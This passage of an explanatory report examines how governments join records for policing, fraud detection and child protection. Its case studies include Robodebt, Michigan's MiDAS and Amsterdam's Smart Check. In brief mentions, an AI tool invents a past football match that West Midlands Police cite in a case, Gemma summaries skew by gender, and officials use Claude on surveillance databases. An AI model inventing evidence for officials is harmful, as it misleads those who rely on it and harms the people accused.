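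Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, expects police to go further, towards what he calls "agentic policing". In his account, they would put all their data into an AI model and ask it for the most likely suspect. The model would do the analysis, and police and prosecutors would have to work backwards to check its answer. Ferguson told Stateline that investigations have never before started from the answer. His worry seems reasonable, because people who already have a suspect may give too much weight to evidence that fits.

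So far this is a forecast. Ferguson also discussed such a tool on a podcast in September 2026, but the notes to Center for Humane Technology's *Flock is Just the Beginning* (2026) clarify that his account was theoretical and that police were not then actively using the tool. No police force seems to have announced one since.

### Britain and Germany

A January 2026 policing white paper committed the British government to developing Police.AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2026), a briefing by the law firm CMS, describes it as a national framework for consistent, coordinated and ethical use of AI by police forces. It is therefore a plan for adopting such systems and can't be placed on the scale yet. London's Metropolitan Police has begun testing software on its own staff. The software analyses sickness absence, overtime and other internal records for patterns that might point to misconduct,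 so it belongs with the systems that produce ranked leads. The Police Federation, which represents officers, called this "automated suspicion".

Several German states use police analysis platforms based on Palantir's Gotham software: hessenDATA in Hesse, DAR in North Rhine-Westphalia and VeRA in Bavaria. Before these platforms, officers had to search each police database separately to find everything the police held on a suspect. The platforms search the databases together and display the connections they find, such as a phone number that appears in two case files. These files can include victims and witnesses as well as suspects. That was one of the Federal Constitutional Court's concerns when it ruled in 2023 that the laws allowing such analysis in Hesse and Hamburg were unconstitutional.

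On this description, the German platforms fall between a search tool and an automated dossier. An officer starts with a person, a number or an event and follows the links from there. The software saves the officer a great deal of searching but does not start investigations on its own.

### Xinjiang

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, the region of China where most Uyghurs live, shows how extensively a government can combine people's records and act on them without a software agent. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the phone app that connected officials to the platform, with help from a German security company. The platform combined information from checkpoints, phones, vehicles, electricity use and officials' home visits. When it found something its rules treated as suspicious, it sent a nearby official to investigate,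 and the official reported back through the app.

The platform could order an investigation if the person buying petrol was not the car's registered owner. Using an unusual amount of electricity could also attract attention. Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the system seemed to run on simple if-then rules, despite the authorities' talk of big data.

The Xinjiang platform belongs with ELITE on the scale, among systems that produce ranked leads. But ELITE shows officers a map when they open it, while the Xinjiang software started the investigation and gave the official a task. It could do this with fixed rules and sources, so a system can direct its users even if it doesn't choose its own queries.

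In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked documents covering one week in June 2017, when the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them to what the government calls education and training and put 706 in criminal detention. In 2020 Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Xinjiang's Aksu prefecture, whom the platform had flagged. These documents mostly concern 2016 to 2018. Much less is public about how the platform works now, including whether it uses language models.

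Sabin reported that officials elsewhere in China have used Claude to query government surveillance databases. This may be the closest thing on record to a government software agent that combines records, but it is unclear from the word "query" whether Claude or the officials chose what to search.

### What outsiders cannot check

The public record does not show ELITE's exact data sources, how accurate its results are, what training officers receive or what safeguards exist for human review, according to Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues. In April 2025 ICE awarded Palantir a $30 million contract for ImmigrationOS, a platform for choosing targets, tracking people who leave voluntarily and organising deportations. A later $29.9 million addendum to a Palantir contract names ELITE, but exactly how it relates to ImmigrationOS is unclear. Just Futures Law, an immigrant rights group, has sued for the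 contracts, data agreements and training material, according to 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE*.

Official inventories of AI can be incomplete. DHS listed 238 uses of AI for 2025, 86 of them in law enforcement, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI*. But the department's inspector general found in February 2025 that it had initially left 66 uses out of its reporting, including ICE's facial recognition system. A tool's absence from the inventory is therefore weak evidence that DHS doesn't use it.

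Autonomy is especially hard to judge from outside because it depends on details that agencies rarely publish, such as which databases the model can reach and whether a person approves each query. A supplier could also change these details after an inventory entry or user guide is published. For example, if Palantir let a language model write its own searches over the data ELITE already holds, officers might still see the same map.

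Some use is never officially recorded. Police officers can paste a case file into a chatbot on their own phones and ask for a summary. Handlogten (2026), in *Are your employees using AI tools you haven’t approved?*, looked for American rules on such unapproved police use and found none above the level of individual agencies. The FBI's security policy for criminal justice information, updated in June 2026, contains nothing on generative AI.

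Senior officers may also not know, or may not admit, that their force has used AI. West Midlands Police in England at first denied using AI to prepare the case for banning Maccabi Tel Aviv fans from a match against Aston Villa. The case cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that the AI had made up.

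## What do governments gain by joining records?

Officials often make decisions that depend on facts another agency holds. A pension fund keeps paying a dead man because its staff never see the death register. Hospital staff treat a child's injuries without knowing that the police have been to her home. Supporters of data sharing start from cases like these, and they have a point, because the staff could not have found these facts in their own files, however carefully they checked.

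Governments can join records in two quite different ways. In a targeted check, one agency asks another a single question ("Is this person dead?") and gets a yes, a no or one figure. With a dossier, an official receives everything the agencies know about the person and looks through it for whatever seems relevant. Most of the measured gains come from targeted checks.

### The argument against "information silos"

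In March 2025 President Trump ordered American agencies to share and consolidate their unclassified records. The White House's *Executive Order 14243* (2025) says the aim is to reduce duplication and help the government detect overpayments and fraud. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) blames decades of restricted access for billions in losses, and cites $236 billion of improper payments in fiscal year 2023. It also calls for "unfettered access" to data from every state programme that receives federal money.

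The best support for the argument for joining records comes from the IBM Center for The Business of Government, which estimated that about 92% of overpayments in high-priority programmes were beyond the control of any single agency. If that is right, pressing each agency to do better on its own will do little to reduce overpayments.

Improper payments are not the same as fraud, however. GAO's *Improper Payments* gives a total of $186 billion for fiscal year 2025. About $153 billion of that was overpayments, and the rest includes underpayments and payments with too little paperwork to judge. Half of the total came from Medicare and Medicaid, the two big public health programmes, where some of the errors lie in how officials screen doctors and other providers. Joining patients' records would not fix those. (GAO also estimates that fraud costs federal agencies between $233 billion and $521 billion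 a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Order 14395*.)

The best-measured American match is a simple one, in which the Treasury's Do Not Pay system compares payments with several lists, including the Social Security Administration's death records. GAO's *Social Security Death Data* (2026) describes the results of giving the Treasury the full death file, which includes deaths reported by the states. The Treasury estimated that in 2024, its first year of access, the file helped it identify, prevent or recover $113.5 million in improper payments, at a cost of $4.6 million. It based this estimate on payments that agencies had identified as improper, its own analysis and agencies' feedback.

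That cost covers only the Treasury's share. Social Security paid the states $23.8 million for death records that year, and the Treasury reimbursed $4.1 million of it. If the Treasury had paid the whole bill, the return would still have been between four and five to one. Agencies using the service send a list of names and learn which ones matched, but they never receive the death file.

This check is clearly worth doing, but the $113.5 million is less than 0.1 percent of a year's improper payments. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Successfully Implements New Safeguard to Stop Payments to Deceased Individuals* reports that the department checked 885 million payments in a later round of screening and flagged about 4,900, or roughly one in 180,000, worth $99 million in total. Agencies still had to review the flagged payments. By comparison, estimated improper payments in traditional Medicare fell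 by $2.9 billion in fiscal 2025. Health officials credited better checks before treatment, though GAO warns that sampling error could explain part of such a fall.

The Cato Institute (2026) cites a much larger total of $11.7 billion for Do Not Pay as a whole, but this counts "potential" improper payments.

The case for the order strongly supports giving an agency the death and income records it needs to pay people correctly, but it doesn't show why officials need access to all unclassified records. In a lawsuit over access to Social Security's records, a federal judge compared the government's method of looking for fraud to "hitting a fly with a sledgehammer". *Data Silos, Dossiers, and Surveillance* (Venzke, 2025), an ACLU paper, quotes the remark and argues for temporary links between databases, each set up for a stated purpose. According to MeriTalk, the CDT guide also accepts that limited,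 targeted sharing can reduce fraud and paperwork.

### How officials calculate a saving

Britain's National Fraud Initiative has been matching public bodies' records since the 1990s. It compares payrolls, pensions, benefits, tenancies and other lists, and sends the mismatches to the bodies concerned to investigate. The Public Sector Fraud Authority's *National Fraud Initiative Report 2022 - 2024* puts its results over those two years at £510.1 million, of which £477.5 million was in England. Only £73.0 million of the English figure was money that public bodies had actually found to be wrongly paid. The other £404.4 million was an estimate of losses that would have followed if nobody had acted. These are the five largest categories:

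| Category (England) | Detected, £m | Estimated, £m | How the estimate works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pensions | 11.7 | 167.8 | Mostly the annual pension times the years until the dead person would have turned 85 |
| Checks by private companies | 0 | 137.8 | A fixed sum per refusal, such as £12,000 for insurance |
| Council tax discount for living alone | 20.4 | 31.5 | Two more years of the discount |
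| Housing benefit | 24.3 | 5.4 | 19 more weeks of the overpayment |
| Disabled parking badges | 0 | 26.8 | £675 per badge cancelled after the holder's death |

Suppose a woman dies at 70 with a pension of £5,225 a year, the average the authority uses for some of its checks. The formula puts the saving at 15 × £5,225, or £78,375, which is what the pension fund would have paid if it had not noticed her death for 15 years. If her family or the fund's own checks would have stopped the payments within a year, the match saved at most £5,225.

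Fixed sums cause other odd results. The number of parking badges cancelled fell by 2% from the previous period, but their estimated value rose by almost 10% because the authority had raised the sum per badge from £575. A car hire company's refusal counts as £7,510 if the initiative's data could not verify the customer at the address given. If Ann Marsh had moved last month and been refused a van, that refusal could have been counted as £7,510 of prevented fraud.

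Audit Scotland's *The National Fraud Initiative in Scotland 2026* (2026) divides the £21.7 million in its latest results into £6.0 million of actual overpayments and additional income, £8.9 million of projected savings, and £6.8 million that is "notional", meaning that nobody can directly recover or collect it. The number of pensions stopped or amended rose from 76 to 108, but their recorded value fell from £6.1 million to £4.8 million, partly because the value depends on how old the pensioners were when they died, which is unrelated to how well the matching worked.

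The Public Sector Fraud Authority's *Cross-Government Fraud Landscape Report 2022/23 and 2023/24* leaves prevented losses out of its chart of progress over time because departments now calculate them differently. Since 2022/23, a panel has had to approve estimates of prevented losses.

Even so, the detected money alone is more than 20 times the £3.2 million in fees that participants paid to take part in the programme. But the fees leave out the time that staff spend on investigations, and detected money is not always recovered. In England, public bodies had begun recovering 92% of the detected money. American agencies do not always run recovery programmes when they should, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

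The savings also don't account for the people whom a match wrongly puts under suspicion. Cheshire West and Chester Council received 456 matches from a pilot that compared council tax records with deaths. It cleared 428 of them and found 16 errors and two frauds, with ten cases still open. The total came to £70,659, or about £155 per match, so the pilot paid for itself if the average investigation cost less than that. But the total seems to include £54,761 in tax owed on one long-empty house. If so, the other matches brought in an average of about £35 each.

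By contrast, when the London Borough of Barnet compared housing benefit claims with student loans, it investigated all 340 matches, found undeclared income in every one and recovered over £1 million. The results probably differed because a student loan is itself income that the claimant should have declared, whereas a death at an address can affect the council tax in many innocent ways. The authority chose both examples for its report, so they may not be typical.

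Larger programmes have the same problem. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses data analysis to choose welfare claims for review. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports estimated savings of £581 million over three years, but it also found that only 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024-25 were incorrect, so four in five reviews were of people whose claims were right. In Australia, the expected savings from the Robodebt scheme came from debts that the government later had to refund.

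### What a fair test would compare

The main gap in these figures is that they don't show what would have happened without the match. A pension fund could find out by setting aside a random sample of its death matches for three months and counting how many of those deaths its normal procedures caught. It would lose a little money on the sample, but it could replace the assumption about 85th birthdays with a measurement of how long the average overpayment lasts.

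The fund should also check a random sample of people whom the match did not flag, to estimate how many cases it misses. It should weigh the gains against staff time, appeals, wrongly stopped payments and the hours that innocent people spend proving their case. It should then compare the results from the joined data with those from a narrower check, because a system that searches ten databases may get nearly all its results from one.

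Forecasts made without such comparisons can be badly wrong. The British government's digital service believes that data analysis could save £6 billion a year. The National Audit Office's *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025) explains that the service extrapolated the savings from one welfare programme to fraud and error across government, without allowing for the cost or effort of achieving them. The auditors called savings so far "relatively modest" compared with the potential savings and the losses to fraud and error.

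### Children and victims

The argument for joining records is strongest after a child has died. Victoria Climbié was eight when her great-aunt and the great-aunt's partner killed her in London in 2000. Several councils, two hospitals, the police and a children's charity had been in contact with her. Lord Laming's 2003 public inquiry report found at least 12 occasions when the agencies could have intervened, and criticised how badly they had shared information.

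But Laming also found failures that no database would have prevented. Doctors at one hospital suspected deliberate harm and social workers in Haringey received the referral. The social workers did not carry out a proper assessment, and they closed her case on the day she died.

The government responded with ContactPoint, a directory of every child in England. It listed each child's name, address, date of birth, school, doctor and any services involved, but contained no case notes. A social worker could use it to find out whom to phone. The next government switched it off in 2010, little more than a year after its launch, so nobody learned whether it would have saved any lives.

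Gaps in police records and checks helped Ian Huntley get a job as a school caretaker before he murdered two ten-year-old girls in Soham in 2002. Humberside police had dealt with a series of sexual allegations against him. Sir Michael Bichard's inquiry found that the force had kept poor records of them, and that Cambridgeshire police had checked the national computer only under another surname he used. A check that reliably showed whether any force had serious allegations against him, under any of his names, might have kept him out of the school.

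Inquiries into children's deaths are good at explaining how one case went wrong, but they don't count the families with equally worrying records whose children came to no harm. They therefore can't show how often a joined file would have led officials to a home where a child was in danger. Supporters of Bristol's database say it has helped protect hundreds of young people, but without a comparison group it is hard to know what would have happened to them otherwise.

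Better evidence comes from Colorado, where the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran a randomised trial. Teams deciding which reports of child mistreatment to investigate could see a risk score, calculated from government records, for some children but not for others. Children went to hospital with injuries less often when the team had the score. This is a gain from combining records, but the teams were already looking at a report about a particular child, and the trial gave them a score rather than more records to read.

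### Solving crimes

Police in northern England interviewed Peter Sutcliffe nine times before they caught him in 1981. He had murdered 13 women. Officers kept their findings on a huge paper card index and repeatedly failed to connect what they had learned in different interviews. A searchable file would probably have helped enormously, and British police adopted a computer system for major inquiries a few years later. However, all the cards belonged to one investigation, so the case is weak evidence on whether detectives should search tax or school records.

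The strongest measured result comes from DNA registers. In 2005 Denmark began registering the DNA of many more people charged with crimes. *The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders* (Anker, Doleac and Landersø, 2021) compares people charged shortly before and after the change. Registration cut reoffending within a year by up to 42%, apparently because people expected the police to catch them. It also made the police more likely to identify those who did reoffend.

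A DNA search is a targeted check in which an officer submits a profile from a crime scene and learns whether it matches someone on the register. Comparable evidence of benefits is hard to find for software that builds files on suspects from many databases. A solved cold case can show that such software helped once, but not how many other searches found nothing or pointed to the wrong person.

### Benefits without repeated forms

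Joining records can also get money and services to people who have a right to them. American children whose families receive food stamps qualify for free school meals, but parents once had to fill in a separate application. Under direct certification, a state compares its list of children in those families with school enrolment lists, and schools automatically sign up the children who appear on both for free meals. Families receive a notice and can decline.

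Congress required every school district to start using food-stamp records to enroll children in free school meals by 2008, and from 2013-14 it set states a target of enrolling 95% of children on the food-stamp list without a form. By the mid-2010s, states were enrolling about nine in ten this way. The share of children who would otherwise have gone without free meals is smaller, since many parents would have sent in the form.

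In a school lunch program, a false match usually means that a child gets a free lunch by mistake. The same error in a fraud investigation can leave a family without income, so an error rate that is acceptable for school lunches may be far too high for fraud investigations.

Checks that calculate an amount need more care. When the US Department of Education imported income data from tax records for student aid in 2024, about 15% of applications received incorrect figures, as Venzke notes, which affected how much support students got. The British government plans a broader "once only" rule that would let public bodies reuse what a person has already told another part of government. This would stay close to the school-meals model only if each body received the one fact it needs rather than the whole record.

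### Which gains need a dossier?

Stopping a dead person's pension, deciding who gets school meals and most job vetting require a yes-or-no answer, while checking a legal aid claim requires an income figure. In a British pilot, the Legal Aid Agency sent the tax authority, HMRC, details of about 600 recipients it already suspected and got their income data back. The check takes minutes, and the National Audit Office reports estimated savings of around £500,000.

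HMRC's systems provide the best case for joining records more broadly. They combine more than 100 datasets to find people whose assets or way of life do not fit the income they declare. HMRC puts the gain at £3 billion to £4 billion a year, far more than the National Fraud Initiative's £510.1 million over two years. A yes-or-no check would not work as well here, because investigators do not know in advance which record will reveal the mismatch. It might be the record of a second home, a business or a foreign account.

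Joining records can help child protection staff, since several minor concerns may mean little until someone sees them together. But it matters whether officials open a file because of a specific concern or search everyone's records to find one. Combining more records also does not guarantee results. The Dutch SyRI system combined many kinds of records to look for welfare fraud and reportedly found very little.

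Even HMRC has been moving away from a single network of all its data. It told the auditors that it now builds smaller networks around particular risks because these work more efficiently. Its published total of £3 billion to £4 billion covers all the datasets together, so it is unclear how much of that would be lost if investigators could use only twenty of them.

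## How often do joined records accuse the wrong person?

Most of the British welfare claims that data analysis flagged for review were correct, but the records used to flag them may also have been accurate. A check can flag an innocent person by mixing up two people's records, or even when every record is accurate and matched to the right person.

### Four kinds of error

A false match could have put a stranger's record in Ann Marsh's file, as the earlier odds showed. A missed match can also do damage. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, which the advocacy group Self Employed Australia posted from the official inquiry, includes a whistleblower's complaint about Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments. The whistleblower complained that the system counted some income twice because it misidentified employers.

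A separate problem arises when a record belongs to the right person but is out of date or was never true. Examples include Ann Marsh's old address and an entry in SAVE, the American system for checking immigration status, that still shows a naturalised citizen as a non-citizen.

Data can also change meaning when one office passes them to another. A housing office may define Ann Marsh's household as everyone who sleeps in the flat, while a benefits office counts only the people who share her money. If the benefits office imports the housing list, her lodger appears as a partner with an undeclared income. Each office's own records are correct, so checking them won't reveal the error.

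People and programs also draw wrong conclusions from correct facts. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes a Dutch case from 1984 that involved no computer. A neighbour who worked for the welfare office secretly noted a male friend's visits to Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three. The office inferred that he might be supporting her and cut her benefits, which she won back in court. More careful record matching would not have helped her, because nobody had confused her with anyone else.

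### Why rare cases produce so many false alarms

Suppose an agency screens a million people, of whom 0.5% are committing fraud. The screen catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else.

| | Fraud | No fraud | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 4,500 | 19,900 | 24,400 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 975,100 | 975,600 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 4,500 of the 24,400 flags, or about 18%, are right, so an investigator can truthfully say that more than four in five are wrong. The company that sold the screen is also correct that it clears 98% of innocent people, because that figure is a percentage of all the innocent people screened, while the investigator's is a percentage of the flags.

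Better detection would hardly help, because even if the screen caught every fraudster, only about 20% of its flags would be right. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise the figure to 69%. The agency could also screen only a group it already has reason to suspect. If one person in ten in that group is committing fraud, about 83% of the original screen's flags would be right. This is a good argument for targeted checks like the British legal aid pilot.

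Cheap agents can increase false accusations because an agency can afford to screen everybody every month. If false alarms were random, a 2% rate per screen would flag about 21% of innocent people at least once in twelve monthly screens. In practice, the same bad record would probably trigger an alarm each time, so fewer people would be flagged, but they would have to clear themselves repeatedly.

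### Robodebt

Robodebt ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it equally among 26 fortnights. It compared this average with the income the person had reported to the welfare agency, Centrelink, for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the person had to show that they had not under-reported their income. If they failed, Centrelink demanded repayment.

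The law, however, based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight. Take a student who earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The year's earnings are A$13,000, so the average is A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100, the software finds an overpayment of A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$2,600. With a 10% penalty the student owes A$2,860. The correct debt is zero. (The amounts and the benefit rule are invented to keep the sums simple.)

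Deanna Amato's case was much like this. She told the inquiry, in testimony that Austaxpolicy quotes, that she had worked full-time for six months and then stopped to study. Centrelink claimed A$2,754 from her. After she sued, it recalculated the overpayment at A$1.48, according to The New Daily's *Centrelink clears robo-debt in legal case* (2019). She had not replied to its eight letters because they went to an old address, and she learned of the debt only when Centrelink took her whole tax refund of A$1,709.87, as The Canberra Times reported. So a stale address had cost her the chance to correct the average. (The newspaper gives the averaging period as three months, while Amato said it was the whole financial year.)

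Few benefit recipients who work earn the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed government data for the inquiry, wrote in Austaxpolicy that among recipients with earnings, the share with a stable income over the year ranged from under 3% on youth payments to between 5% and 10% on parenting payments. The department also had a warning from a pilot. According to extracts from Self Employed Australia, the inquiry concluded that if the full scheme had the same results, 60% of the planned interventions would end in debts that were probably inaccurate.

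The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million of this from about 381,000 of them. These totals count debts that had no legal basis, but some of those people did owe the money. The settlement has a category for people whose debt, once Centrelink recalculated it properly, was at least as large as the sum it had taken. The totals therefore don't give an error rate.

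The government refunded the money, paid about A$112 million in a 2021 settlement, and in June 2026 won court approval to pay up to A$475 million more in compensation. The New Daily (2026) reports that about 125,000 people have registered for a share and that the scheme has cost the government over A$2.4 billion. The budget package that introduced the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

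### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan made nearly the same mistake with unemployment insurance, and it went further by accusing people of fraud. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) compared claims with other records, including employers' quarterly wage reports. In many cases it issued fraud findings against claimants automatically.

The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports a review of 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings made by computer alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that the computer had begun and then passed to an investigator. MIRS News Service put the total at 43,928 reversals, or about 70% of the cases. The 93% figure that also circulates comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases,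 reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

One cause of false accusations was averaging a worker's earnings over the whole quarter. A worker who earns $7,800 in the first six weeks and then loses her job averages $600 a week over all 13 weeks, so she appears to have hidden work during the seven weeks she was unemployed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of one batch of 6,872 reversals to this practice, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed.

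However, the final review gave a different main cause. It stated that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. Both accounts can be true, since the batch was only about a sixth of the reversals. If the final review is right, MiDAS often found a real overpayment and then wrongly inferred a motive. "85% wrong" therefore refers to the accusation of fraud, and does not mean that 85% of the claimants owed nothing. (The agency was reviewing its own decisions, so it had some reason to favour this explanation.)

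According to testimony to the Maryland General Assembly, Michigan charged people it accused a penalty of 400% of the supposed fraud, the highest in the country, and could immediately collect from their wages and tax refunds. By August 2017 the state was refunding more than $20.8 million. A court approved a further $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024) reports that about 3,000 people share it. That is a small part of the 49,910 people in the review, partly because eligibility depended on when the state first took someone's money (Michigan Public, 2022).

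### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefit, used a risk-scoring model to help choose which claims staff should check. The Pulitzer Center reports that the authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The country's data protection regulator found in 2020 that the model used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as an input, and called this discriminatory.

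The model was only one cause of this. Investigators also pursued parents simply because they used a childminding agency under suspicion. However a parent came to their attention, officials applied the law so severely that a missing document or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family the whole year's benefit, which might be tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary committee's December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority.

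No one can calculate the model's error rate from the number of victims. The records were often correct in showing that a form was incomplete, but officials treated incomplete forms as fraud. The model's score helped decide whose forms they read most closely. The government resigned in January 2021 and offered each wronged parent at least €30,000.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built Smart Check with these failures in mind. The model was meant to screen welfare applications and pick out those that deserved an investigation, a job caseworkers did by hand. It used 15 facts from municipal records, such as a person's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses, and left out nationality, gender and age. The city consulted outside experts, tested the model for bias and gave journalists several versions of it.

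The first version of Amsterdam's welfare fraud algorithm did badly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analysed its results on real applications, which city investigators had rechecked without consequences for the applicants.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
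| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those whose applications were fine | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth. The figures imply that investigators judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in this sample worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. When groups differ like this, a model that makes mistakes can't produce equal results for both on every measure, so the city had to choose which one to equalize. It chose the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

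To even out the results, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Applications that had deserved investigation counted more if the applicant had a Western nationality and less if not. The city did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. On the test data, this removed nearly all of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants.

The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 new applications in 2023, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. With so few applications, some of this may be chance. The model was also meant to flag fewer people than caseworkers had, but it flagged more, and it was hardly any better at finding applications that needed a closer look. The city stopped the pilot that November, after spending about €500,000.

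Differing base rates explain part of the failure. The city had trained the model on past investigations, more than half of which were warranted, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A cutoff that suits the training cases will flag far too many people in ordinary use. Lighthouse Reports thought a higher cutoff could easily have fixed this, but found the reversed bias harder to explain.

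Accounts of the pilot differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human review alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the manual process. If it had, the comparison with caseworkers uses their results from other applications. Those results weren't good either, since the city's own test had shown that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Amsterdam went back to the manual process after the pilot.

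### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Agencies usually respond to worries about false flags by promising that a person will check each one. Michigan's figures suggest that this helps but is far from enough, since the agency still reversed 44% of the fraud findings that had gone to an investigator. The investigators may also have helped less than the lower reversal rate suggests, because the computer chose which cases to refer to them, and those cases may have differed from the start.

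In the screening example, suppose reviewers clear 80% of the innocent people and mistakenly clear 10% of the guilty. They would pass on 4,050 correct flags and 3,980 wrong ones, so even with fairly good reviewers, about half of the accusations would be wrong.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment with ordinary citizens, participants followed advice more when it fitted a stereotype about the ethnic group of the person it concerned, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants did not do this, but they took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal and may have been unusually careful.

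In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse see a risk score, and for a time a software fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were more likely to depart from the score's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault.

The difference from Australia is probably due to the information staff could use. Allegheny's call screeners had heard the caller and could look up the family's records, so they could compare the score with other information. The Australian whistleblower said that Centrelink officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already provided. A reviewer under that restriction can confirm that the software followed its rule, but not that the person owes the money.

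Summaries by language models could put more reviewers in the same position. In 2025 Sam Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, copied the case notes of 617 people receiving adult social care in England, changed only the person's gender, and had language models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma tended to describe men's health problems in stronger terms than identical problems in women, while Meta's Llama 3 did not. Newer models may do better than Gemma, but a manager who reads one summary could not notice the problem, because each summary is plausible by itself. Trials that plant errors in such summaries and count how many caseworkers notice them are hard to find, although an agency could run one in a few weeks with old files.

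### When other systems copy the error

A wrong entry does more harm once other offices act on it. Centrelink sent the tax office and banks notices, most of them generated automatically, ordering them to hand over people's money. It also used debt collectors, and people with unpaid debts risked an order forbidding them to leave Australia. In Michigan, a finding of fraud could lead to a criminal referral. The tax office, the bank or the prosecutor then saw a debt or a fraud finding, with no sign that it was based on an average.

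The Dutch tax authority kept a list of suspected fraudsters, known as FSV, with about 270,000 people on it. Some were listed without good evidence, and entries stayed for years. Officials used the list to refuse people payment plans. The authority also shared information from it with other public bodies, so someone who cleared their name at one office could still be a suspect at another.

When an original record is corrected, the correction also has to reach every copy. If five offices hold copies and each independently applies a correction nine times out of ten, all five copies will be corrected only 59% of the time. A written dossier is harder to correct than a database, because no program can reliably find and change one sentence in a paragraph that somebody saved two years ago.

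Copies of one accusation can also look like independent evidence. In the screening example, one flag means an 18% chance of fraud. A second flag from an equally accurate test with independent errors would raise this to about 91%, but if the second flag is a copy of the first, the chance is still 18%. An agent that finds the same accusation against Ann Marsh in the housing, tax and police files can't tell whether the entries are independent or copied unless each file shows where its entry came from.

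## What harm is done when the records are correct?

Suppose every office has corrected its records, and everything in Ann Marsh's file is now true and about her. A hospital treated her for a broken wrist in December. The housing file shows that she asked for new locks in January. Her son's school has a note that only she may collect him, and in February she changed her benefit claim from a couple's to a single person's. A clerk would think little of any one of these entries, but an official who reads all four will probably guess that she has left a violent partner, which she may have told nobody.

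Her records contain no errors, so correcting them can't help her. Writers on privacy disagree about what has gone wrong, and a few think nothing has.

### Small facts that add up

The American law professor Daniel Solove (2007), in *"I've Got Nothing to Hide" and Other Misunderstandings of Privacy*, calls the problem aggregation. Officials can combine details that a person might not bother to hide and learn something that she would hide. Open Rights Group's *A Taxonomy of Privacy* notes that American courts have recognised this problem. In 1989 the Supreme Court let the FBI withhold a man's rap sheet from journalists, even though the separate police and court records used to compile such a sheet are often open to anyone.

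In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), Helen Nissenbaum retells a story about aggregation from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest remarks that the first person to confess to him had committed a murder. Later a man greets the priest at a party and mentions that he was the priest's first penitent. Anyone who heard both remarks knows that the man committed murder.

As an account of harm, aggregation explains how joining records produces new knowledge, but not when doing so is wrong. Most people would be glad that the guests found out. A pension fund that checks the death register also learns something new by combining two lists, and hardly anyone objects.

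María Angel and Ryan Calo similarly object that Solove's whole list of privacy problems, which includes aggregation, has no clear boundaries and so gives no way to tell what counts as a privacy problem. In *Against Privacy Essentialism*, Solove (2026) replies that firm boundaries do more damage, because courts and agencies then overlook any harm outside them. That seems right for a legislature listing things to worry about, but an agency deciding whether to connect two particular databases needs more than a list.

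### The setting where she gave the fact

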